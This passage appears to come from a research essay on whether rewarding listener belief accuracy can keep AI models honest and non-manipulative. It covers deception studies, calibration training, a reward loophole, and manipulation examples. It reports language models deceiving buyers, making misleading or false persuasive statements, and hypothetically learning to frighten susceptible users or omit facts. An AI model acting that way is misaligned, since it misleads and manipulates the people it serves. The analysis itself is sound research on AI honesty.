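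Training on human feedback lowered misalignment scores in the nutrition task and raised them in the house task. In the nutrition task, an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's openly available language model, scored 0.44 before instruction tuning and 0.13 after it. In the house task, a larger Llama model went from 0.20 to 0.67. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuning reduces deception where the task rewards correct facts and increases it where deceiving helps the speaker succeed. This agrees with what Liang and colleagues found in their simulated shop.

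Other results don't fit as well with the idea that the score tracks deception. When the group instructed sellers in the house task to lie, misalignment fell for four of the eight models. For the large tuned Llama model, it fell from 0.68 to 0.47, while an instruction to be honest raised it to 0.75. The paper suggests that safety training may override an instruction to lie, and that a model told to be honest may add so many caveats that it misleads the listener. Errors in the belief estimates could also explain these results.

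### Training a seller to inform

In the training experiment, the group had the eight-billion-parameter Llama model play the house seller and used reinforcement learning to reward low misalignment over a whole conversation. They trained it on about 9,700 dialogue examples and tested it on another 2,400. The best version scored 0.11 on misalignment, compared with 0.49 for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, a 77.6% reduction. Its reward for the sales task was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53.

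The loss is about a quarter of the task reward, though the paper describes it as no significant sacrifice. Some loss was to be expected because the designers made sure that the house never had everything the buyer wanted, so a seller who stops hiding the house's faults should attract fewer visits. A simpler method, supervised training on a filtered set of dialogues, reduced misalignment only to 0.25 but kept the task reward at 0.52.

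The size of the improvement is hard to interpret because the published scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and 0 does not mean "no change". Before rescaling, scores in the house task mostly lay between −1 and 0.5. If that range was rescaled linearly, a conversation that changed nothing would score about 0.67. The ordinary model's 0.49 would then mean that it already left buyers better informed on average, and the training would have made an informative seller more informative. Any percentage reduction in the score also depends on where the scale places zero.

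The paper does not identify any of its sample dialogues as the trained seller's, so it is unclear how that seller improves beliefs. The obvious way is to describe the house correctly, and the simulation leaves few others. Abdulhai and colleagues model the listener as naive, meaning it takes each stated feature to be true with high probability. They also treat the features as independent, so learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Such a listener drops a false belief as soon as the seller tells the truth about that feature, and lies can only create or protect false beliefs.

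The group notes that correlated features would break this link between honesty and accuracy. If a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, the buyer may wrongly infer that it also has many bedrooms. Falsely calling a small house big may lead the buyer to infer, correctly, that it has many bedrooms. The group left out such cases because human annotators would have found them hard to judge. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding listener accuracy can make a seller more informative when honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward.

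### Linguistic calibration

The group's measure of belief misalignment records each belief as yes or no, so raising a buyer's confidence in a true claim about a product from 51% to 99% does not improve the score. An earlier training method, from Band and colleagues, does reward changes in confidence. In 2024 they defined *linguistic calibration* by the forecasts that a text enables its readers to make, and they trained a model to achieve it.

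The intended reader is someone like a doctor, who reads a model's note on a patient and must then predict the diagnosis to choose a treatment. Ideally the model's reward would depend on how well the treatment turned out, but such outcomes are hard to collect and to trace back to a particular text, so the method scores the reader's forecast instead. If the reader gives the correct answer a probability of p after reading the text, the model's reward is log p, which is log loss with its sign reversed. The reward doesn't depend on what the reader believed beforehand. No text can change the reader's earlier error, so the text that produces the best final forecast also produces the largest improvement.

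The first of two training stages teaches the model to express confidence in words. Band and colleagues had a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write eight paragraphs in response to each request. A stronger model then merged the eight into one, expressing high confidence in claims that appeared in most of them and low confidence in claims that appeared in only one or two. Fine-tuning on the merged paragraphs taught the Llama model to write such paragraphs directly.

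The second stage is reinforcement learning on trivia questions. The model receives a question rewritten as a request, such as a request to describe a famous novel whose young hero hides in an apple barrel at sea. It responds with a paragraph, and a simulated reader answers the original question from that paragraph alone. One neural network lists the possible answers in the paragraph, and a second assigns each a probability. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

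This simulated reader creates a loophole because its probabilities do not have to add up to 1. If a paragraph led it to assign 0.9 to each of two rival answers, the log loss would be only 0.11 whichever was correct, compared with 0.69 for an even split. The designers therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the gap between the total probability and 1. With their weight of 5, the penalty in this example would be 4. They also prove that the adjusted reward is strictly proper for any weight above 1.

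For comparison, they trained a second model from the same starting point but rewarded it only for including the correct answer. The calibration error below is the expected calibration error of readers' forecasts.

| Test | Accuracy: rewarded for correctness | Accuracy: rewarded for readers' forecasts | Calibration error: rewarded for correctness | Calibration error: rewarded for readers' forecasts |
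|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, human readers | 59.6% | 60.1% | 0.404 | 0.116 |
| Trivia, simulated reader | 63.3% | 64.7% | 0.367 | 0.108 |
| Science exam questions | 56.1% | 56.9% | 0.439 | 0.213 |
| Biomedical questions | 38.0% | 38.9% | 0.620 | 0.342 |
| Biographies | 39.9% | 46.8% | 0.601 | 0.266 |

The comparison model's output contains no expressions of doubt, so the simulated evaluation gives all its claims a confidence of 1, and its calibration error equals its error rate. Much of the gap therefore exists because only one of the two models states its confidence. The first stage alone reduces the error for human readers from 0.404 to 0.163. Rewarding the readers' forecasts reduces it further to 0.116, and this second reduction is the evidence for using listener accuracy as a training reward.

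The sample texts show how the model earns this reward. One request is about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns. The correct answer is a silencer, but the comparison model confidently credits him with the Maxim machine gun. The calibrated model gives a 50% chance to the Maxim gun, 25% to a silencer and 25% to "the machine gun". It still favours a wrong answer, but a reader who accepts its probabilities has a log loss of 1.39, while a reader who is certain of the machine gun has an infinite log loss.

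The model also expresses doubt when it is right. It gives *Treasure Island* a 75% chance of being the book with the apple barrel and *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* 15%, while the comparison model simply names the right book. In the biographies, it makes more vague but correct claims. Band and colleagues attribute its higher accuracy there to this tendency, which means a biography can score better while telling the reader less.

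The human results come from readers who were almost as trusting as the simulated house buyer. Band and colleagues told them to set aside what they already knew and interpret the paragraphs literally. The researchers kept 15 of 117 candidates after two rounds of tests, and later dropped five whose answers had come to differ too often from a language model's. The results show that the text contains well-calibrated information for a literal reader, but not how far ordinary readers with opinions of their own would change their minds.

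### Removing the path or blocking the deception

Both of these methods change what the speaker is rewarded for. In 2023, Sahbane and colleagues instead experimented with a speaker that had its own goal, which deception may help it achieve. They compared path-specific objectives with their shield against deceptive policies.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It either defends or retreats, and an opponent who sees this choice but not the signaller's strength decides whether to attack. The signaller gets 2 points if the opponent does not attack. It also gets 1 point for defending when strong or retreating when weak. If it deceives the opponent by always defending, the opponent never attacks and the signaller averages 2.9 points. An honest signaller retreats when weak, which invites an attack, and averages 2.8.

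With a path-specific objective, the signaller can earn only the point for doing what suits its type, so it learns the honest policy. The shield starts from a policy known to be honest and searches for one that scores better. It rejects the policy of always defending, which would deceive the opponent whenever the signaller is weak, so the signaller scores 2.8 points under both methods.

In the second game, the listener bets on a hidden number, which is 0, 1 or 2. The speaker usually gains when the bet is correct, but in 10% of rounds it gains more when the bet is wrong. A speaker without safeguards misleads the listener in those rounds, so the listener is right 90% of the time. With a path-specific objective, the speaker learns nothing, so the listener can only guess and is right one time in three. With a shield, the speaker reports the true number in every round, so the listener is always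 right.

The shield kept more of the speaker's reward because it removed only the extra gain from misleading the listener. The path-specific objective also removed the gain from informing the listener, and in this game the speaker had no other source of reward. In the first game, the honest policy's payoff did not depend on the opponent's beliefs, so cutting the path through those beliefs did no harm.

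A shield permits a speaker to inform people but gives it no reason to do so. The speaker in the second game tells the truth because it profits from correct bets. If it had no stake in the bet, a meaningless message would pass the check just as easily. A reward for listener accuracy would give the speaker a reason to inform people.

The check in these experiments covers every possible situation, and the second game has six. Sahbane and colleagues acknowledge that this may be intractable for realistic problems, where a developer might have to test a random sample of situations instead. Their method also needs a safe starting policy, and they assume that the listener's strategy stays fixed while the speaker learns.

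### The answer key

In each of these experiments, the correct answers were known. The designers of the house task chose the house's features, the trivia questions came with recorded answers, and the hidden number was available for the deception check.

An error in the answer key makes the score wrong. In a sample from the nutrition task, the key marks as true the claim that cutting out all carbohydrates boosts energy, although Abdulhai and colleagues list this claim as false in their description of the task. The nutritionist says that cutting out all carbohydrates can cause a short-term loss of energy but may help in the long run. The patient then stops believing that it boosts energy, which counts as a move away from the truth.

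A developer can train a model on questions with known answers and then use it on questions that have none. The linguistically calibrated model learned from trivia questions and was still better calibrated than the comparison model on biomedical questions. But its calibration error was about three times as high on the biomedical questions as on trivia, and Band and colleagues could measure that increase only because experts had already answered the biomedical questions.

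## More accurate beliefs that lead to worse decisions

A developer who rewards a model for making listeners' beliefs more accurate usually hopes that the listeners will also make better choices. David Krueger, an AI researcher who later worked with Carroll and colleagues on their account of manipulation, replied to Armstrong's argument from explanation with an example in which more accurate beliefs lead the listener to make a worse choice.

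### Krueger's two options

A listener can play one of two slot machines, Red or Blue. She expects Red to pay 1 and Blue to pay 2, but on average Red pays 1/2 and Blue pays 2/3. She is too optimistic about both but ranks them correctly, so she would play Blue. A speaker then shows her many genuine results from Blue and none from Red. She concludes, correctly and with high confidence, that Blue pays about 2/3. She still expects Red to pay 1, so she switches to Red.

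| | Red | Blue | Total squared error | She plays | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True payoff | 1/2 | 2/3 | | | |
| Her estimates before | 1 | 2 | 2.03 | Blue | 2/3 |
| Her estimates after | 1 | 2/3 | 0.25 | Red | 1/2 |

Her total error falls by 88%, and she loses 1/6 on every play.

Every result the speaker showed her was real, and she drew no false conclusion about Blue from them. The patient who hears only about the one positive test out of ten, by contrast, overestimates her chance of cancer. The expected-accuracy test rules out that kind of selective report but allows the speaker's, because the listener's estimate for Blue moves to exactly what the evidence supports.

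Krueger nevertheless argued that it should count as manipulation if the speaker did it intentionally. A speaker who knows both payoffs can see that the listener's two mistakes happen to leave her with the right choice, and that correcting only the larger one will change that choice. An adviser who had only seen results from Blue might innocently send the same data, which would get the same accuracy score.

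A speaker can also do this harm without intending it. If a model is rewarded for accuracy and there is no limit on how much it can say, it will report on both machines, since correcting the estimate for Red earns it another 0.25. If it can make only one report, reporting on Red earns 0.25 and leaves the listener playing Blue, while reporting on Blue earns 1.78 and leads her to play Red. The model therefore earns more by making the report that costs her money.

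Asking the listener whether she wanted the data would not have protected her. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a theorem that, under broad conditions, rational agents should expect to do at least as well if they get information before deciding. Krueger gave the listener's estimates a standard deviation of 1. If that describes her uncertainty about each machine's average payoff, she would expect to gain about 0.08 per play from learning what Blue pays, because she might discover that it pays less than Red. Only someone who already knows both payoffs can foresee the loss. If her initial uncertainty is well calibrated, a speaker who always reported on Blue would help listeners like her on average. The theorem does not guarantee this for a speaker who checks both payoffs and then reports on Blue only when the report will hurt the listener.

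### The question missing from the list

The total error in the table covers the listener's beliefs about what Red pays and what Blue pays, but her choice depends on whether Blue pays more than Red. With the same uncertainty about the averages, her credence that Blue pays more falls from 0.76 to 0.37 after she sees the data. Blue does pay more, so her squared error on this question rises from 0.06 to 0.40. The message passes if the overseer scores the two payoffs but fails if the overseer scores the comparison.

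If the comparison is added to the list and all three questions get equal weight, the message still passes, because the total error falls from 2.09 to 0.65. It fails only if the comparison gets more than about five times the weight of each payoff. That threshold is arbitrary, because recording the payoffs in cents instead of dollars would multiply their squared errors by 10,000 and leave the error on the comparison unchanged.

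A health warning in Britain had a similar effect. In October 1995, the Committee on Safety of Medicines announced that "third-generation" contraceptive pills carried twice the risk of blood clots of older pills. *The risks of telling all* (Stewart-Brown, 1996) gave the rate for the newer pills as 1.5 cases per 10,000 women per year, half the rate among pregnant women. A woman who switched to an older pill halved her risk, but one who stopped taking the pill and became pregnant doubled it. Suppose a woman had put the risk at 0.75 per 10,000 for her pill and 1 for pregnancy. The warning would correct the first figure to 1.5 but leave the second unchanged, so pregnancy would now seem safer than the pill.

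Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health Information and Health Outcomes*, compared the periods just before and just after the announcement and estimated that conceptions rose by about 7% and abortions by 9%, mostly among women under 25 of lower socioeconomic status. They also say that later evidence disproved the doubled risk. If so, the warning is not an example of a true statement causing harm. However, a meta-analysis cited in *Ischemic Stroke in Women* found that third-generation pills carried 1.7 times the clot risk of second-generation pills, so the warning was probably close to the truth. The press may share the blame, since *Prescription trends for combined oral contraceptives and thromboembolism incidence in Japan* attributes the British reaction to exaggerated media reports as well as to the strongly worded alert.

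AI systems can give a one-sided impression without leaving out any facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 language model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts about a decision in each of 160 invented scenarios. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal such as raising enrolment. The goal barely changed which facts the models included, but it led them to put favourable facts earlier and to describe the facts in more flattering terms, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900".

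An overseer who quizzed readers on the six facts might find that both summaries had informed them equally well. The quiz would not measure readers' overall judgement of the offer, where any difference would appear. Giannouris and colleagues analysed the summaries but did not test readers, so we can't tell from their results how far that judgement would move.

The missing question is also hard to spot by reading the conversation. In the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders made technically true but misleading statements in 37% of conversations and false ones in 51%. Human and AI judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. Liang and colleagues had the same difficulty with their categories of misleading language, which include paltering. Agreement among their human raters was between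 0.03 and 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### Scoring every question equally

An overseer who scored all questions equally, to avoid choosing among them, would reward trivia. In the television shop, the false claim that Option A is an 8K set raised the buyer's squared error by 0.65. If the chatbot also tells her three true facts about the remote control, and each moves her from 0.5 to certainty, her error on those questions falls by 0.75. Her total error is then lower than before the conversation, so the rule would permit the conversation despite the lie.

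In *Repugnant Accuracy*, the philosopher Brian Talbot gives an extreme version of this problem. He argues that if every accurate credence adds some value, then some vast collection of barely accurate credences about whether there are particles at arbitrary points in space must be better than near-certainty about everything humanity will ever learn. He considers this obviously false. Averaging accuracy instead of adding it up does not help, because a person who knows one truth and has no other beliefs would then do as well as someone who knows everything. Talbot concludes that accuracy about some topics must be worth nothing, or almost nothing.

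### Weighting questions by the listener's decision

The natural fix is to multiply the squared error on each question by a weight. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) derives such weights from the decisions a person expects to face. The question of whether it will rain gets more weight than the question of whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd, because people are much more likely to have to act on a belief about rain.

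Some evaluations of AI systems already do something similar. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), which examines what customer-service agents disclose, counts information as relevant only if it would change or enable the user's next action. For example, if a customer believes her order was cancelled, the fact that it was delivered would be relevant. This standard does not fit Krueger's example well. The results from Blue are relevant because they change what the listener does, but the results from Red would not have changed her choice on their own, even though she needs them to make sense of the results from Blue.

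Weighting the comparison between the machines heavily enough gives the right verdict, because the listener's error on that question rises. But the weights then depend on what she wants. Levinstein imagines Alice deciding whether to take an umbrella. Her loss is 4 if she is caught in the rain without one, 1 if she carries one in the rain and 2 if she carries one on a dry day. She therefore takes it if her credence in rain is above 0.4.

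Suppose Alice has a neighbour who minds getting wet half as much as she does, so he takes an umbrella only when he thinks the probability of rain is above 0.67. Both start at 0.5, and on a day that stays dry, a true forecast moves both to 0.3. Their beliefs improve by the same amount. Alice leaves her umbrella at home and saves 2, while the neighbour gains nothing because he was already going to leave his behind. An overseer who weights the improvement by its effect on decisions must know how much each of them dislikes getting wet.

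It is safe to assume that people playing slot machines prefer more money, but there is no similar agreement about what is better in a news feed or a conversation about politics. Carroll and colleagues expect attempts to define which changes in belief are harmful to be politically contentious. The accuracy criterion was attractive because it seemed to avoid this dispute. An overseer could ask listeners to set the weights, but a speaker can influence those too. For example, if a chatbot persuades the television buyer that resolution hardly matters, it lowers the penalty for lying to her about resolution.

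Weights also cause a problem if they depend on how things turn out. Levinstein (2018), in *An objection of varying importance to epistemic utility theory*, points out that the importance of one fact often depends on another, and shows that the usual scores then stop being proper. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of arriving and, if it does, an 80% chance of flooding a basement that would otherwise stay dry, so the chance of a flood is 8%. An overseer decides that beliefs about flooding matter nine times as much if the storm comes, and multiplies the squared error by 9 in that case. The 10% chance of a storm then counts as much in the expected penalty as the 90% chance of no storm, and a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting a 40% chance of a flood, five times the true risk. The overseer can avoid this problem by fixing the weight for each question in advance.

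### Requiring better decisions

The overseer could instead judge the decision directly. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition by which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. The report on Blue is harmful under this definition because without it the listener would have won 2/3 per play instead of 1/2.

This repair replaces accuracy with welfare, and the two can conflict. Suppose the listener has seen the results from Blue and is about to play Red, and the speaker tells her that Red loses 1 on every play. If she believes this, her squared error on Red rises from 0.25 to 2.25, but she returns to Blue and wins 1/6 more. A rule based only on her decision would permit the lie.

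A rule that requires better decisions would also have trouble with unwelcome truths. In the same discussion, a reader suggested that an AI could choose which facts to share by estimating their value to the listener. Krueger replied with an example, credited to Mati Roy, of a speaker telling someone a true and informative fact whose only effect is to make them sadder. For instance, a man might learn that a dead friend never liked him. Knowing this improves none of his decisions, so the rule would forbid telling him. If the rule counts his feelings as part of his welfare, the case against telling him is stronger still. Yet Krueger thought that sharing such a fact did not really seem like manipulation, but allowed that someone could argue it was.

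A weaker rule would require the AI's influence to make beliefs more accurate without making decisions worse. It would forbid the report on Blue and the lie about Red, and it would allow the sad truth as long as feeling worse did not count as a worse decision. But the overseer would still have to predict what the listener will do and judge which choice is better for her.

### What accuracy still guarantees

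Krueger's example shows that making beliefs more accurate is not enough to make influence legitimate, but it gives no reason to permit influence that makes them less accurate. Accuracy also still limits how bad a decision can be, because someone who picks whichever of two options looks better can never lose more than the sum of her errors about them. For the slot machines, that limit falls from 1.83 to 0.5 when the listener sees the results from Blue. Her actual loss rises from zero to 0.17 because her two large errors had happened to put the machines in the right order.

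More accurate beliefs lead more reliably to better decisions when a decision depends on a single yes-or-no claim and the overseer scores that claim. If it is going to rain, raising Alice's credence in rain may make her take the umbrella but cannot make her leave it behind. Many questions people ask an AI are like this, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. Krueger's problem arises when a choice depends on several beliefs and the speaker corrects only some of them.

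A speaker often does not know which decision the listener faces, as with an encyclopedia or a general-purpose chatbot answering a stranger. General accuracy is then a reasonable target, since a proper score averages over the decisions a belief might guide. When the decision is known, as with a shopping assistant, the overseer should score the accuracy of the comparison the buyer is about to make. The overseer also needs to fix the questions and their weights before seeing the conversation, because almost any message that corrects one belief and makes another less accurate will pass under some choice of weights.

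## True beliefs produced by fear or manipulation

Even when the overseer has picked the right question and can score the answer, the accuracy criterion does not account for how the listener came to believe it. Suppose a smoker tells a chatbot that smoking does not cause lung cancer. One version of the chatbot shows her the figures and explains where they come from. Another shows her pictures of diseased lungs, describes her children at her funeral, and carries on until she is too frightened to disagree. Both conversations leave her equally confident that smoking causes lung cancer, so they get the same score.

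Many people would object to the frightening version. They would argue that some ways of changing a person's mind are wrong whatever belief results, and that some of those ways produce more accurate beliefs. If both claims are true, making a belief more accurate is not enough to make influence legitimate.

The argument does not require manipulation to be always wrong, a view few philosophers hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. A more moderate view is that manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is always a moral reason against it, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. If nothing else could have convinced the smoker, a defender of the accuracy criterion could reasonably say that learning the truth about lung cancer outweighs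 the wrong of frightening her. But the figures convinced her just as well, so the fear gained nothing. A developer who rewards only listener accuracy does not train the chatbot to try the figures first.

The defender could instead claim that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there are few if any defences of this view. People can agree that a nudge helps those it affects and still disagree about whether it wrongs them.

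### Bypassing reason, pressure and faulty emotions

Kenton and colleagues propose a definition of manipulation for AI systems that produce text. A message is manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the AI, and does so because the message bypassed her rational deliberation, gave her a faulty mental state, or pressured her with a penalty for not doing what the AI says. They say this would include images of the dangers of smoking. They accept that result because they would rather know about such behaviour even when it helps the person, and they take no position on whether manipulation is always wrong.

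They judge whether the AI benefits by its training objective. If a developer rewards a chatbot for listener accuracy, then every true belief it produces benefits the chatbot. Oddly, the frightened smoker's case therefore meets their condition about benefit as fully as the case of a buyer who gives a high rating to a chatbot that lied to her.

The rest of the definition combines rival philosophical accounts of manipulation, which have different implications for the smoking image. If bypassing reason means influencing someone without any deliberation on their part, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, the image does not qualify, because the smoker sees it and can think about it. The image may qualify if bypassing reason means using any non-rational influence, but so does dressing up for a job interview.

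Experiments on cigarette packets suggest that people can still think about a warning when its picture frightens them. *Graphic Warning Labels Elicit Affective and Thoughtful Responses from Smokers* (Evans, Peters and colleagues, 2015) compared picture warnings with text-only warnings in a four-week randomised trial and found thoughtful responses as well as emotional ones. *Influence of Health Warnings on Beliefs about the Health Effects*, an experiment in four Asian countries, found that pictures of specific diseases can teach people about the effects of smoking, especially less familiar ones.

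On the pressure account, a manipulator penalizes a person for refusing to go along. A chatbot would do this if it threatened to stop talking to the smoker unless she agreed with it. Showing her the image does not penalize disagreement, because smoking causes cancer whether or not she agrees with the chatbot.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Beliefs fall short when they are false, attention when it dwells on something of little relevance to the choice, and emotions when they do not suit the situation. Noggle later extended this into a "Mistake Account" that also covers pressure. On this account, pressure gets people to make another kind of mistake, which is to act against their own better judgement.

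Noggle's account is the most useful one for testing the accuracy criterion because it applies the idea of error to more than beliefs. The criterion assesses the smoker's credence, but Noggle's standards would also apply to how frightened she is and what she is thinking about, which can be badly wrong even when her credence is exactly right.

Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, distinguishes deception, which gives a person false information, from manipulation, which interferes with how the person's judgement works. In Cohen's example, a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and buyers come to think the pills are stronger than identical orange ones, although the company has told them nothing false. If the blue pills were stronger, the same interference would have left buyers with a true belief and so met the accuracy criterion.

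### Smokers who already overestimate the danger

Whether a frightening image makes a smoker's belief more accurate depends on what she believed before. Viscusi, a leading researcher on perceptions of smoking risk, asked survey respondents how many of 100 cigarette smokers would get lung cancer because they smoke. People tend to give very high answers. *Perceptions of health risks of cigarette smoking* (Krosnick, Malhotra and colleagues, 2017) reviews later surveys in which Americans aged 14 and 15 gave an average of 61.4%, and those aged 20 to 22 gave 52.6%. Krosnick and colleagues put the real risk of dying of lung cancer at about 3% for people who smoke a pack a day for twenty years from age 20.

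Suppose the evidence supports a risk of 3%, and two smokers see the same image. One had thought the risk was 0.3%, and the other 50%.

| Estimate before | Estimate after | Expected squared error | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | falls by 0.0007 | falls by 0.04 |
| 50% | 70% | rises by 0.23 | rises by 0.49 |

The image passes the expected-accuracy test for the smoker who underestimated the risk but fails it for the smoker who overestimated it. If the overseer averages over everyone who sees the image, one smoker whose estimate rises from 50% to 70% cancels out the accuracy gains of about 300 smokers whose estimates rise from 0.3% to 3% when accuracy is measured by squared error, or about 11 when it is measured by log loss.

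Krosnick and colleagues criticise the evidence that people overestimate smokers' risk of lung cancer. Viscusi's question leaves out how much the smokers smoke and for how long, so it has no single right answer. Asking only about people who get cancer also tends to inflate the estimate. If the survey had asked how many of 100 smokers would *not* get lung cancer, the average answers to the two versions would probably add up to more than 100.

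They instead asked people how many of 1,000 smokers would get lung cancer, and how many of 1,000 people who had never smoked. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the *relative risk*, which is how many times more likely smokers are to get the disease. Most current smokers, former smokers and people who had never smoked considerably underestimated it.

The same person can make both mistakes. Suppose a smoker thinks that 500 of 1,000 smokers and 200 of 1,000 people who have never smoked will get lung cancer, and the real numbers are 30 and 3. She thinks smoking multiplies the risk by 2.5, but the real figure is 10. If a frightening image raises her estimate for smokers to 700, her ratio rises to 3.5, which is closer to the truth. But the difference between her two estimates grows from 300 to 500, which is further from the real difference of 27.

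The slot machine example suggested that the overseer should score the comparison the listener is about to make, but here there are two possible comparisons, and scoring them leads to opposite verdicts. The difference between a smoker's and a nonsmoker's cancer risk is the amount of risk the smoker would avoid by not smoking. But people seem to use the ratio of the two risks. Krosnick and colleagues found that beliefs about relative risk were associated with starting and quitting smoking, while beliefs about the difference were not. This is only a correlation, and smokers may adjust their beliefs to justify their habit.

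Many people underestimate the danger of smoking. In the survey reported in *Lung cancer screening beliefs in Armenia*, 40.5% of respondents thought their risk of lung cancer was about the same as a non-smoker's, and another 10.8% thought it was lower. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* argues that people widely underestimate the hazards because most of the diseases take a long time to develop, and because many people know of someone who smoked until 85 and died peacefully.

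These smokers are enough to support the objection, which requires only that fear make some people's beliefs more accurate. The accuracy criterion does restrict fear, since it forbids frightening smokers who already overestimate the risk. But while a cigarette packet shows everyone the same picture, a chatbot can ask a smoker what she believes. If a developer rewards the chatbot for making listeners' beliefs more accurate, it could learn to frighten only the people who underestimate the risk. El-Sayed and colleagues warn that personalisation can make scare tactics more effective against people prone to anxiety, so the chatbot might also learn which of the people who underestimate the risk are easiest to frighten.

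### Fear that fits the facts

A defender of the accuracy criterion can reply that frightening a smoker is not always manipulative. Lung cancer is frightening, and someone who can recite the figures but feels nothing may not have taken them in. On Noggle's account, fear is faulty only if it does not suit the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that graphic portrayals of the dangers of smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. El-Sayed and colleagues also allow for this, since they define *fearmongering* as exaggerating or inventing dangers and say good reasoning takes relevant emotions into account.

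This is a convincing defence of showing an honest picture of a diseased lung once to someone who thinks smoking is harmless, but it works less well for other uses of fear. Suppose the chatbot brings up the smoker's funeral every night when she says goodnight. Everything it says is true and her estimate of the risk stays accurate, but she can no longer sleep. Her fear is out of proportion, and a score based on her credence does not measure that fear.

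The overseer could try to score the fear as well. The evidence gives a target number for a credence, such as 3%, but there is no such number for how afraid a person should be of a 3% risk, so someone would have to judge which emotions are fitting. The defence therefore saves the honest picture by relying on a standard that is not part of the accuracy criterion.

The defender might add that an AI cannot avoid affecting people's emotions, since any description of lung cancer has some emotional tone. People defend nudges similarly. A surgeon has to describe an operation somehow, and patients are more likely to choose it if they hear that 90% survive than if they hear that 10% die. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers with the case of Jones, who is on a crowded subway train with a rival for the same job. Passengers on such a train will inevitably bump into each other, but this does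 not entitle Jones to push the rival out just as the doors close. Similarly, an AI is not entitled to choose whichever emotional effect changes a smoker's mind fastest just because it cannot avoid having some effect.

### Leaving out a fact that would mislead

Someone can also manipulate a listener using only sound reasons. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) describes Anna, who is discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would probably take as evidence against her view. She doesn't mention them because she believes they would mislead him.

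Breakey uses the term *rational manipulation* for cases where a speaker tries to persuade someone of a conclusion she believes is true and justified, but deliberately leaves out a true fact because she fears it would mislead him. The term applies only if the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. It does not cover sales pitches, because customers know they are hearing one side. It also does not cover a speaker who lacks the time to mention everything, though this excuse gets weaker as a conversation gets longer.

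A chatbot could do the same to the smoker. It might give her good evidence that smoking causes lung cancer but omit that most smokers never get the disease, in case she concludes that smoking is safe.

The expected-accuracy test rewards this kind of omission. Suppose that the evidence as a whole supports a credence of 0.9 in some conclusion and the listener starts at 0.5. The chatbot has three options:

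| What the chatbot does | Listener's credence | Squared distance from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the awkward fact | 0.90 | 0 |
| Mentions it and explains why it is weak evidence | 0.85 | 0.0025 |
| Mentions it without explanation | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The AI that told a patient about only one of her ten tests failed the expected-accuracy test. But here, leaving the fact out brings the listener closer to what the evidence supports, so the chatbot gets its highest reward by doing so.

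Breakey concedes that the listener benefits from gaining a true belief he might not otherwise have had, but thinks the speaker treats him wrongly. The speaker predicts where the listener's reasoning will go wrong and arranges what he knows so that he reaches her conclusion, instead of giving him the evidence and letting him make up his own mind. Breakey also points out that her method fails a "sunlight test", because it would not work if he knew what she was doing.

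Breakey lists several later harms as well. The listener may drop the belief when he comes across the missing fact. He also loses the chance to correct the mistake in his reasoning. If he discovers that the speaker hid something from him, he may stop trusting her even when she is right. A defender of the accuracy criterion can therefore also reply that manipulation only looks good because the overseer measured the belief too early.

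This reply is stronger than it may seem. Suppose a listener who later discovers the omission feels tricked, and their confidence drops to 0.3, a squared error of 0.36 relative to what the evidence supports. Mentioning the fact and explaining it leaves a squared error of only 0.0025. If more than about one listener in 144 eventually discovers the omission, the honest explanation has the lower expected squared error, and an overseer who checked people's beliefs a year later would reward honesty.

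But the reply makes the case against manipulation depend on how often people discover it. An AI that supplies most of what a person reads could make discovery very unlikely, and a reward for long-term accuracy would give it a reason to do so. Anyone who accepts the first premise of the objection also thinks the omission wrongs the listener even if he never finds out. Breakey allows that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare, urgent, high-stakes cases, but not in ordinary life. People also overestimate their own rationality, so speakers will often be wrong about which facts are misleading.

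### Process harm and outcome harm

El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish *process harm*, which comes from the way an AI influences someone, from *outcome harm*, which comes from the result. Rational persuasion and manipulation can both cause outcome harm. Only manipulation causes process harm, and it always does, because it damages a person's autonomy or the integrity of their thinking. The frightened smoker could therefore suffer a process harm while benefiting from the outcome.

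They concentrate on process partly because outcomes depend so much on the person. An AI that persuades people to count calories might help one user reach a healthy weight and harm another who is already underweight. They also think that people agree more about which processes are harmful, and that developers can do more about them. Process harm is also likely, in their view, to lead to outcome harm, since people who have trouble thinking clearly make worse choices. If the two were correlated strongly enough, an overseer could measure one and infer the other.

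*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) built on this distinction to test Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The study ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about a topic. About a third of them read one-sided cards. The rest talked to the model, which had a hidden goal of moving their view in a particular direction. In half of these conversations, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. In the other half, they did not ask for manipulation and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

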